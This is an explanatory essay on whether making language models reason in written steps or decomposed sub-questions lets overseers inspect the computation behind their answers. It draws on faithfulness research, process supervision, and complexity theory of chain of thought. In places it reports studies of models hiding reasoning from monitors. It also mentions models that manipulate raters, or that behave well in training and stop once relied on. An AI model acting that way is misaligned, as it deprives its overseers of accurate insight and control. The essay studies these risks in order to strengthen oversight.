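# Does making AI work in slow, inspectable steps change the computation being overseen?

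## One pass, written steps and separate questions: what is being compared

A large language model is a program that continues text. For a great many questions it can give the answer at once, without showing any working. Developers often make it go more slowly. They train or prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, or they split the question into smaller ones and have the model answer those separately. Working this way tends to improve the answers. It also leaves a written record, and people who oversee AI systems have come to rely on that record. Developers typically set one advanced model to watch another, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the watching model reads both the other's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. (The institute is a British government body that tests new models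 before their release.)

Reading that text is useful only if the text has the right connection to the computation behind the answer. Slowing the model down might expose the existing computation without changing it, replace it with a different one, or add a commentary that doesn't affect it.

### How a language model produces text

Software cuts a model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Each layer updates the list at every position in the text, using information from earlier positions. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A forward pass is one run of the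 input through all the layers, and it yields one token.

To produce a sentence, the software adds the new token to the end of the text and runs another pass over the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of its input. Once it has written "Guster has four members", every later pass can use the word "four", just as if a person had typed it.

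Nobody can read a forward pass directly, because it consists of arithmetic on lists of numbers that researchers can so far only partly interpret. The tokens are ordinary text. In the standard design, the top layer's output has to become a token before the bottom layer can work on it. Later positions can also use numbers computed at earlier positions, but only in higher layers than the ones that produced them.

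### One question in three arrangements

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of getting an answer out of a model. It used questions that take more than one fact to answer, such as this one from the HotpotQA collection about two rock bands: "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" The model was a relative of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and is several generations old, but the methods work the same way with any language model.

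To get an immediate answer, the researchers wrote out the question with its two choices, yes and no, and then began the model's reply themselves with "The correct answer is choice" and an opening bracket. The model had only to supply the letter, which takes one forward pass, so any recall and comparison has to happen within the layers. The overseer sees only the letter, which would look the same whether it came from comparing two remembered numbers, a vague association between the bands, or a tendency to answer "no" to questions of this form.

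In the slower arrangement, the model writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer and that the model can read back as it writes. The researchers began the reply with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. Suppose it writes that LostAlone had three members, that Guster has four, and that the numbers differ. The researchers then ask for the single most likely answer in a follow-up message, and the model again gives a letter. The overseer can now check three statements, two of them against a reference work.

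Each pass that produced a token of that chain took as input the question, the choices, any remark the user had added, and the chain so far. The pass that produces the answer letter also takes the question as input. It can take the answer from the chain or compute it from the question as it would with no chain, and the overseer sees the same text in both cases.

In 2023 researchers mostly had to prompt models for a chain of thought. Current reasoning models write one because their developers trained them to, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading it for misbehavior as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The two kinds of chain deserve different amounts of trust. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that thinking out loud moves more of the relevant computation into natural language. But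 they add that a model that is only prompted to think out loud is under the same pressure to make its chain look helpful and harmless as it is with anything else it writes.

The remaining arrangement is decomposition, which splits a question into simpler sub-questions and combines their answers. The research organization Ought built a program around this idea, which it called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning tasks into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a version that uses three kinds of call to the model.

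One call receives the full question and writes the sub-questions, which here ask how many members LostAlone had and how many Guster had. The researchers instructed the model to write each sub-question for someone who would never see the original problem, so it should not mention "the teacher", for instance, without explaining which teacher. A fresh call then answers each sub-question, given only that sub-question, standing instructions and a few unrelated examples. The input to the call about Guster therefore doesn't mention LostAlone or the comparison between them. If a sub-question can't be understood on its own, the model should reply "Unknown"; the researchers' example was a question about the name of "the dog" with no further context. A last call receives the original question, the choices and the sub-questions with their answers, and picks a letter.

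Some questions have parts that must be answered in order. To find the maiden name of the wife of basketball's all-time leading scorer, the model first writes three sub-questions about who the scorer is, who that person's wife is, and what her maiden name is, leaving gaps in the last two for earlier answers. When the answer "LeBron James" comes back, the model copies it into the second sub-question, which becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" The first step affects the second only through those copied words.

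In this arrangement, an overseer can read the sub-questions, the answers and the final letter, and can see exactly what text went into each answer. Separate calls share no internal numbers, so the record of what passed between them is complete. The passes within each call are no easier to inspect than before. The isolation is also incomplete, because the last call sees the original question again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues told the model to defer entirely to the sub-answers, but acknowledged that it could still ignore those that did not fit its biases.

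They also tried a halfway form, in which the model writes sub-questions and answers in the same format but in one continuous context. For one sample question, whether The Shins formed before Paramore, this form and the isolated form produced the same two sub-questions and the same two answers, 1996 and 2004, in the same words. But in the continuous form, the context already included the comparison and its answer choices when the model wrote "1996". If the user had added "I think the answer is no", that remark could have influenced the date directly. In the isolated form, it could have done so only by changing the wording of a sub-question. An overseer who saw only the list of steps could not tell which form had produced it.

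### What "the same computation" can mean

The slow version can be the same computation as the single pass in two senses. The two may give the same output for every input, which anyone can test by running both and comparing. Or they may use the same method, reaching the answer through the same intermediate results. If the single pass never works out how many members Guster has, a chain of thought that states the number follows a different method, even when both answer "no".

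In another sense, the question is whether the answer depends on the steps shown, which requires no comparison with a fast version. If the answer depends on the chain about Guster, changing "four" to "three" in that chain should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

Any of these can hold without the others. A model might work out both numbers inside its passes, choose its letter from those internal results, and also write the numbers down correctly. The text would then match the method, but deleting it would not change the answer. With isolated sub-questions, the answer might depend entirely on the steps, while the method, and even the answer, differed from what the model would have produced in one pass. Researchers use "faithfulness" for the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The word can cover a match in method as well as dependence, but most tests measure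 dependence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues list as a limitation that they had no access to the ground truth about the model's reasoning.

Cognitive scientists had to distinguish matching answers from matching methods long before language models, when they began to write computer programs as theories of human thought. A program might solve the same puzzles as a person and fail at the same ones, but use a different method. The standard treatment is Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984). In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) calls two different mechanisms "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same input-output behavior. Strong equivalence requires the same algorithm. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller says that two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and, in any system that can run both, each intermediate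 state S of one has exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other. The states must also follow the same order, so that where one procedure leads from S1 to S2, the other leads from f(S1) to f(S2).

An usher who must report the attendance in a 300-seat theater can count heads, or she can count the empty seats and subtract from 300. These methods are only weakly equivalent, because they give the same answer as long as everyone has a seat to themselves, but they share no steps.

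Buller's own example, which he takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, is a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. This rule fits:

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

Two rules can produce the same outputs through different steps. One computes a product from n and then adds n, while the other computes the same product and adds (2n − n). For the input 6, both get 120 from the product. The first rule then adds 6, while the second doubles 6 to 12, subtracts 6 and adds the result. The outputs match for every input, and Flanagan was inclined to accept either rule as an explanation of the computer. Buller objects that the rules imply incompatible accounts of the states the machine passes through. Accepting either is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the outputs.

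When two methods would give the same answers, other evidence, such as response times, can favor one over the other. Buller cites a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, who showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds and two seconds later asked whether a particular digit had been on it. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. They seem to have gone through the whole list every time, even after finding the digit. Stopping at the match would have been more efficient, and an onlooker would probably have written that down as their method.

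Psychologists also had people talk while they solved problems. Pylyshyn thought the transcripts were useful for slow, deliberate tasks, but he warned that people may mix after-the-fact rationalizations with real intermediate steps. He also warned that people often leave steps out, so a step's absence from the transcript is poor evidence that it did not occur. Both warnings apply at least as much to a model's chain of thought.

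Strong equivalence also depends on what counts as a single step. Pylyshyn discusses a concern raised by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who pioneered the computer modeling of problem-solving, that the essential work may happen "inside" an operation the theorist has treated as basic. A description of the steps would then be true but superficial. In a chain of thought, the line "Guster has four members" takes several forward passes to write, each through every layer. If the model is simply recalling a fact, the line leaves out little. In a harder problem, most of the thinking may happen in the forward passes that produce a line such as "so the best plan is the second one", and the line wouldn't show it.

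### Why an overseer needs to know which sense holds

Suppose the theater's form has a box for the number of empty seats. The usher counts 212 heads and works backward to write 88 in the box. Every line of the form is correct, but a manager who checks the subtraction is checking a method that nobody used. If the usher had miscounted the heads as 210 and written 90, the subtraction would still have been correct, and the manager would have had to recount the seats to find the mistake. The method also matters on other evenings. When parents start holding small children on their laps, working backward from a correct head count will give too few empty seats.

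For AI systems the aim is monitorability, which the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Matching answers give an overseer only part of that. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Ned Block describes an extreme case, a machine that converses by typed messages for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and Block imagines programmers writing in advance one sensible reply to everything the other party might type at each point. By looking up these replies, the machine does as well in the test as a person would, with "the intelligence of a jukebox", but it has no replies for anything typed after the hour. Block grants that such a machine is far too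 large to exist. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence, but his example also shows that a finite run of good answers is weak evidence about the process that produced them, or about what that process will do outside the test.

Overseers therefore need different things for different jobs. Someone who wants correct answers to a familiar kind of question can compare answers. An overseer who wants to predict how a model will act in new situations, or to find a motive it has not stated, needs to know something about its method. An overseer who plans to correct a bad step, or to stop the model when one appears, needs the answer to depend on the steps, because otherwise correcting a step won't change the answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models reason better without writing anything down. It concludes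 from this and other imperfect indicators that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

People disagree about the sense in which slowed-down AI does the same computation, or should. Ought and others who favor process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, hold that inspectable steps should replace the hidden process, so that the system has no separate method for the steps to misreport. Others argue that on hard problems a model cannot reach the answer within its passes alone, so the written steps are the computation or a necessary part of it. Skeptics reply that the model settles its answer inside the passes, and that the written steps are a separate account of that computation, which may or may not be accurate. Some also doubt that thought can be divided into steps and still work, because someone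 who does one step without seeing the whole problem may lack what made it solvable.

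## The view that inspectable steps should replace the hidden process

People who hold this view want to replace the single pass, which nobody can read, with a different process that people can follow and would approve of. When Ought described its plans in 2018, it did not aim to copy everyday human reasoning, and it expected that making thought explicit would change how people think.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, and Jungwon Byun gave the general argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine learning systems on a spectrum from what Ought calls process-based systems to outcome-based ones. In a process-based system, developers break the task into steps that people understand, and supervise those steps directly. An outcome-based system is trained "end to end", meaning that training adjusts all the parts together to make the final results score as well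 as possible.

A system can have labeled parts without being process-based. MuZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go without human examples, has three neural networks. One turns what the program observes into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and a third estimates the state's value and suggests moves. Training tuned all three jointly for reward, so the states that pass between them need not match any position a player would recognize, even though the second network looks like a model of the game.

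Most practical systems fall somewhere between supervising the process and supervising the outcome. A question-answering system might have one part that writes search queries, one that picks out passages and one that summarizes them. If developers train each part on examples of people doing that job, the system is close to pure process supervision. If they let the first part learn whatever queries lead to highly rated answers, the system moves toward outcome supervision.

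### Why judge the steps and not the result

The case for inspectable steps is strongest where results come late or are hard to judge. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI to help with work where outcome data is expensive or impossible to get, such as forecasts over decades and government policy.

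*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Developers could train an AI to imitate human judgments, but those judgments may be far from the best. They could train it on how transit systems actually turn out, but each new data point takes ten years. In practice, developers often choose something they can measure soon, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system trained hard to get high ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the people who give the ratings.

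*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, Ought, 2023) adds that outcome feedback can produce work that looks good, and even systematic, but is worse in ways that are hard to measure. In the extreme case, a model behaves as intended throughout training and stops doing so once people rely on it. Feedback on steps weakens the incentive for such behavior, because evaluators approve a step for being sensible at that point, whatever happens later.

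One reader of the 2022 essay doubted that this would hold up as systems grow. The reader argued that people may learn more about how a system will fail from knowing the outcome and environment it was trained for than from thousands of lines of human-written procedure. That is plausible where developers can state the outcome and measure it. They can't do either soon enough for the transit system, so the objection mostly doesn't weaken the central case.

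### Down the tree and back up

Ought's early design used people as workers, whom models were meant to learn to imitate later. Each question opens a workspace where one worker has a short time, perhaps 15 minutes, to answer it or write sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different worker, who has the same choice. Workers see their question and the answers to any sub-questions they asked. Each worker divides a budget among their sub-questions, which limits the size of the tree. Anything too long to fit in a question, such as a book, is passed as a reference that a worker can open in pieces.

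Ought has used the question of whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. A small tree for it could look like this:

- Was the study double-blind?
  - Were the participants unaware of which treatment they got?
    - Did the study use a placebo?
      - Which paragraphs mention a placebo?
      - According to this paragraph, did some participants get a placebo?
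    - Could participants tell which group they were in?
  - Were the researchers unaware of who got which treatment?

Suppose the study tested a migraine drug. The top worker receives the question and a reference to the paper, and asks the two sub-questions below it. The worker who gets the one about participants asks two more. The worker on the placebo question first asks which paragraphs are relevant, learns that only paragraph 12 is, and sends it to a new worker, who reads a few sentences, replies "yes" and quotes "identical sugar pills".

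The workers then pass their answers back up. The worker checking for a placebo reports that there was one. The worker above combines this with a reply that participants didn't know their group, and reports that they were blinded. On the other branch, a worker finds that the nurses who recorded the headaches had a list of who was taking what. The top worker, who hasn't read paragraph 12, learns from two short replies that the participants were blinded but the researchers were not, and answers that the study was not double-blind.

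If the final answer is wrong, an overseer can go down the same tree to find where the error occurred. Reppert and colleagues built software for this that records the input and output of every call, so a developer can tell whether a program picked the wrong section of a paper or picked the right one and misread it.

The amplification step in the method of Christiano and colleagues has the same shape, one level at a time. It starts with a human expert, H, and a model, X. To answer a question Q, the human writes a sub-question Q₁ and a copy of X answers it with A₁. They repeat this a fixed number of times, k, and then the human writes the final answer A. The record is

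(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

The researchers call the human and the copies together Amplify^H(X). X starts out answering at random, so at first the human is on their own. X learns to give the human's simple answers, which lets the human handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and X then learns those answers too. (This training keeps the answers and discards the steps, which raises a separate problem for an overseer.)

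Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computing tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. In one task, the model had to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 positions has been applied many times. If σ is the shuffle and x the starting position, the rule for an even number of shuffles is

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find where an item lands after 12 shuffles, the algorithm computes where it lands after six, and then where an item starting from that position lands after six more. The copy that does the second computation needs the halfway position but not the original one.

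### Steps that nobody has to narrate

An overseer who reads a chain of thought has to ask whether the text reflects what produced the answer. In the tree, any kind of computation inside a worker may have produced the reply "yes, there was a placebo", but the worker above receives only that reply. Changing it to "no" changes the next worker's input, so the reply is part of the computation whether or not it is an accurate account of anything.

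Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, carried this to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Each move had its own calls to a model. A call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to write the next move and the position it led to. In simplified form:

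xᵢ₊₁ = ψ(M(φ(xᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the written state before a step, φ puts it into a prompt, M is the model, and ψ extracts the new state from the model's reply and discards the rest, including any reasoning the model wrote. If a wrong position were accepted, the next call would start from it.

Small steps also made errors easier to catch. The system asked for several independent replies at each step and accepted the first one to get k votes ahead of any other. If a single reply is right with probability p, and the right answer competes with one wrong alternative, the chance of getting all s steps right is

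[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a lead of two votes, a million-step run would succeed about 35% of the time. A lead of three raises that to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, and the run finished without a mistake.

This is good evidence that written messages can carry a very long computation. It is weaker evidence about harder work, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one.

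The argument also depends on the workers actually being isolated. If the top worker in the double-blind tree can open the paper, it can ignore what the others found, although Ought's design would record that it had opened the paper. A worker that is a language model may also remember a well-known study from its training, and limiting what it is told doesn't remove that knowledge.

### What each worker still hides

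The view depends on two assumptions, that the computation inside each worker is harmless even though nobody reads it and that enough hard tasks can be split.

Each inspectable step still involves hidden computation. When a model decides whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, it does so in forward passes that are as opaque as any others. Splitting the task may even increase the total amount of unreadable computation, since the Tower of Hanoi run needed at least three calls for every move. But it shortens the longest stretch of that computation between one readable message and the next.

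Some steps hide more reasoning than others. Someone has to decide which sub-questions to ask, and a worker who never asks whether the researchers knew who got which treatment will call the migraine study double-blind on the basis of correct but incomplete answers. Someone also has to combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues note that for the transit system, this takes value judgments about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. Both steps can be split further, but at some point a worker makes a choice, and much of the thinking may happen in making it.

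Copies of one model may also make the same errors. Voting corrects errors only to the extent that they are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues found steps where they were not. In tests on the Hanoi run, when the software accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two replies were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding such replies helped, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting. These were ordinary mistakes, with a correct answer to compare against. A bias shared by every copy would pass the vote if it appeared in short, well-formatted replies.

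On a forum where Ought took questions, Yonatan Cale raised the general worry that the sub-models will themselves be misaligned, pursuing something other than what their developers intended. Stuhlmüller replied, in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, that the parts should be easier to make safe than the whole. He argued that smaller models are less likely to be scheming unnoticed, and that researchers have a better chance of understanding what happens inside them. Narrow, well-specified tasks also make it easier to collect plenty of feedback on the kind of input the model will actually get, and to attack the model with tests aimed at its weak points. Stuhlmüller and Byun had made a related point in their essay about models that can hide extensive knowledge from people, such as a branch of science people cannot follow. They thought this risk is lower when a model has little computation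 and memory. They claimed only that each reduction helps, and did not expect to remove the hidden part altogether.

This seems right, but only if the models are small as well as the questions. A large model that answers a small question still has everything it learned in training, though it has less information about the overall task. A worker that sees one paragraph and is asked about placebos can hardly tell which answer would tilt the final verdict, so even a model disposed to mislead would find it hard to do so on purpose. This limit doesn't apply to the worker at the top, which has information about what the question is for.

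Christiano has considered going much further by restricting each worker to a limited set of possible inputs. He speculated that about 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 10⁸ two-word phrases. His main concern was that some input, such as a misleading argument, might corrupt a worker and spread to the others. With a set as small as 10⁸, developers could also run the worker on every input it can receive and record what it does, so it would hardly matter that its inner workings stayed hidden.

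A worker who can read only two words at a time, however, can't do much of what people do by taking in a whole page or picture. To recognize a cat, the system would have to build up from claims about single pixels to claims about lines, and then to claims about pointed ears. The view therefore depends more on its second assumption as each step becomes safer.

In favor of that assumption, Christiano and colleagues point out that organizations routinely outperform individuals, and that copies of a model have no office politics or conflicting incentives. Their training method also doesn't need the collaboration to be efficient, since the model could still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. But they concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole, and others doubt that such problems can be split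 at all. *When to Use Subagents* (2026), which studied when an AI agent should hand parts of its work to others, found that delegation tends to help when the parts are loosely connected, but that a single agent often does better when they depend heavily on one another. It also warns that splitting work can bring failures that are harder to audit, including opaque coordination between the agents.

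Efficiency matters because developers can choose between process supervision and outcome-based training. In 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead, since models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call, and splitting tasks into steps had raised accuracy on three of Ought's own research tasks. But they wrote that without better tools for building process-supervised systems, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance.

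## The view that on hard problems the written steps are the computation

Ought set out to build systems that would have to work through readable steps. On another view, ordinary language models already have to do this on hard problems. A forward pass has a limited number of layers. If a problem takes more successive operations than those layers can perform, the model must write down an intermediate result and run another forward pass with that result in its input.

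The relevant measure is serial depth, the number of computations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. A problem can require a lot of work but have little serial depth. Adding up 1,024 prices takes 1,023 additions, but a large enough team could finish in ten rounds by adding the prices in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, works like such a team, since each layer processes every position in the text at once. A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

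In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory, which holds intermediate results for further reasoning. They argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through the chain of thought at some point. If so, an overseer who reads it is reading part of the computation.

### Eight swaps under five cups

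Five cups stand in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone then swaps the cups in eight pairs of positions, in this order: 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, 1 and 4.

A model that writes out its reasoning can apply the swaps in turn. The first moves the ball to position 3, the second leaves it there, the third moves it to position 4, and so on. The chain lists where the ball is after each swap:

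3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 1, 4

Each entry depends on the one before, so this method takes eight steps in a row.

A faster method works out what each pair of neighboring swaps would do to a ball in any position, then combines the pairs without following the ball.

| Round | Swaps combined | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
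| 1 | 5 and 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The last row sends a ball from position 1 to position 4, the same answer as before. The four results in the first round don't depend on one another, so a network can compute them at the same time. The task takes three rounds. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round, so a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

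The two methods give the same answer for every possible sequence of swaps, but they are not strongly equivalent in Buller's sense, because their intermediate states differ. The slow method has a state for the ball's position after the third swap. The fast method has no such state, because it combines the third and fourth swaps before applying either to the ball. It also computes that the last four swaps would take a ball from position 2 to position 3, which the slow method does not compute. If a model found the answer by the fast method and then wrote out the slow method's list, every entry would be true, but the positions after swaps 3, 5, 6 and 7 would have played no part in finding the answer.

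Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can use the pairing method for any process with a fixed set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. They call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the process has steps. Some processes have even shorter shortcuts. For example, a single layer can work out whether a light is on after many presses of its switch by counting the presses and checking whether the number is odd. With up to four cups, a fixed but possibly large number of layers is enough for any number of swaps. Five cups is the smallest case for which nobody knows a fixed-depth method of reasonable size.

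Training can also produce shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, with one to 16 layers, on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, including shuffles of five items, the best of 20 trained models was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. With so few layers, the models can't have gone through the 100 steps one at a time, though the researchers did not claim that the models used the exact methods in the paper's proofs.

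The difference in method affected accuracy when the inputs changed. In one task, the models had to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. They had trained on strings that were about half 1s, and they did worse as 1s became rarer or more common, and on strings longer than those in training. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models count the 1s and then convert the total to "odd" or "even", which fails for totals that were rare in training. Models that learned to write down the running state after each input, with their attention weighted toward recent text, stayed perfectly accurate on both tests.

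### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Shortcuts also make the argument from serial depth harder to complete, because a problem that people solve in many steps may have a solution with few. Anyone who claims that a model must write out its steps has to rule out every such solution. Complexity theorists, who study the resources that problems require, have tools for this. They describe a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine a few bits, and ask how many layers of gates a problem needs as its input gets longer.

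They group problems into classes, five of which matter here. Each class in the table includes all the problems in the classes above it. For the first three, the number of gates must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube.

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Solvable by a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, however long the input |
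| TC⁰ | The same, with added gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1, which makes counting possible |
| NC¹ | Solvable with two-input gates in a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length |
| L | Solvable by an ordinary computer whose working memory grows only with that logarithm |
| P | Solvable by an ordinary computer in a polynomial number of steps |

The pairing method shows that the five-cup problem is in NC¹. The problem is also among the hardest in that class. If a fixed number of layers could solve it for any number of swaps, a fixed number of layers could also solve any other problem in NC¹ for inputs of any length.

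Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Earlier work had placed transformers that answer at once inside TC⁰. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within L, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where so few tokens would help. With about as many tokens as the input has, the model can follow any process with a fixed set of states, including the five cups. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bounds for an input of length n and t written tokens are

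TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left side means that a transformer can do with t tokens whatever a Turing machine, a simple computer, can do in t steps. In the proof, the transformer carries out one step of that machine with each token it writes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result using circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The transformer writes the value of one gate at a time, reading each gate's inputs from earlier tokens. Once a value is in the text, the bottom layer can read it, so every layer is available to compute the next gate.

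Their paper also explains why a very short chain adds so little. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the model may write ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1. Only 1,024 chains are possible, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. Because no step has to wait for another, a wider circuit can do the same work as the chain.

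Li and colleagues then trained small transformers to combine shuffles of five items. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, while models that learned to write the partial results could solve the task. Models that saw the partial results during training but could not write them before answering did worse than those that wrote them, so the extra information in training does not explain the whole gain. These results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' success on a similar task, because combining 100 inputs in pairs takes about seven rounds and their models had up to 16 layers.

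Both sets of theorems describe idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. To show what a chain adds, they also assume a simplified form of attention (the operation that brings in information from earlier positions) and a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

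The limits on models without a chain also mostly depend on an unproved conjecture. Researchers widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody had proved it when these papers appeared. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, still describes the larger classes as "believed" to be more powerful. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 separated two classes of algebraic problems, but it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). One version of the limit needs no conjecture. If a network stores every value with a fixed number of digits, Li and colleagues place its single pass inside AC⁰, and mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot follow the five cups or even tell whether a long string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s.

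The older limits also concern only perfect performance. A model might fail on some inputs, as the theorems require, and still be right on nearly all of them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Ceiling of a Task* by defining a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy any fixed-depth circuit can reach. They prove that replacing a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler, reduces accuracy to the ceiling or below, however the model was trained. For a problem closely related to the five-cup problem, the ceiling is the accuracy of pure guessing, assuming the same conjecture. Their small transformers behaved as predicted. Those that learned to write the running result were right at every length tested, up to 128 inputs. Models without a chain did well on short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Adding layers increased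 the length at which this happened.

### Needed text and rationalizing text

These results suggest a distinction that Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) also draw, between reasoning text that a model needs for its task and text that rationalizes an answer it has already reached. For instance, a model asked about the two rock bands may settle on "no" as it reads the question and then write an accurate chain of thought that it didn't need. But if a problem takes more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, the model has no answer until it has written some of those steps.

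An overseer can't tell from the words alone whether the model needed to write them. A model that can't combine swaps within a pass needs to write out the list of eight positions, but a model that can combine them may write the same list as a rationalization. Whether the steps are needed depends on how hard the problem is for that particular model, so a chain that one model needs may be optional for its successor.

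Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish between the necessity to think out loud and the propensity to do so. A model with only the propensity tends to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to. Monitors can still catch misbehavior that way, but the propensity may weaken, for instance if training rewards shorter chains or the model detects that its reasoning is being read. Necessity is harder to train away. They say that current models have an "externalized reasoning property", meaning that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain as working memory, and that people can understand the chain by default. They don't know how much of the monitoring success so far came from necessity and how much from propensity.

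*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how Emmons and colleagues tested whether models can hide reasoning that they need. Emmons and colleagues chose settings in which a model did well only with a chain of thought, then looked for prompts that would let it do the task without a monitor noticing the behavior in question. The models struggled to avoid detection. This is better evidence for monitoring than a test on easy questions, where a model could leave out the revealing steps. But it shows what those models could do at the time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually work.

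### Measuring how far a model can go unread

If a chain of thought is trustworthy because the model needs the text, overseers will want to know how much the model can do between readable steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. Counting layers measures it only roughly, because layers differ between model designs. They instead break each operation into elementary ones that take at most two numbers. Adding four numbers then counts as two steps, because the two pairs can be added at the same time and their sums added next. The depth is the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same job. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so in practice the method gives an upper limit.

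For Google's Gemma 3 models, with T as the length of the text in tokens, the limits are

4,370 + 8 log₂ T for the smallest model

11,322 + 20 log₂ T for the largest

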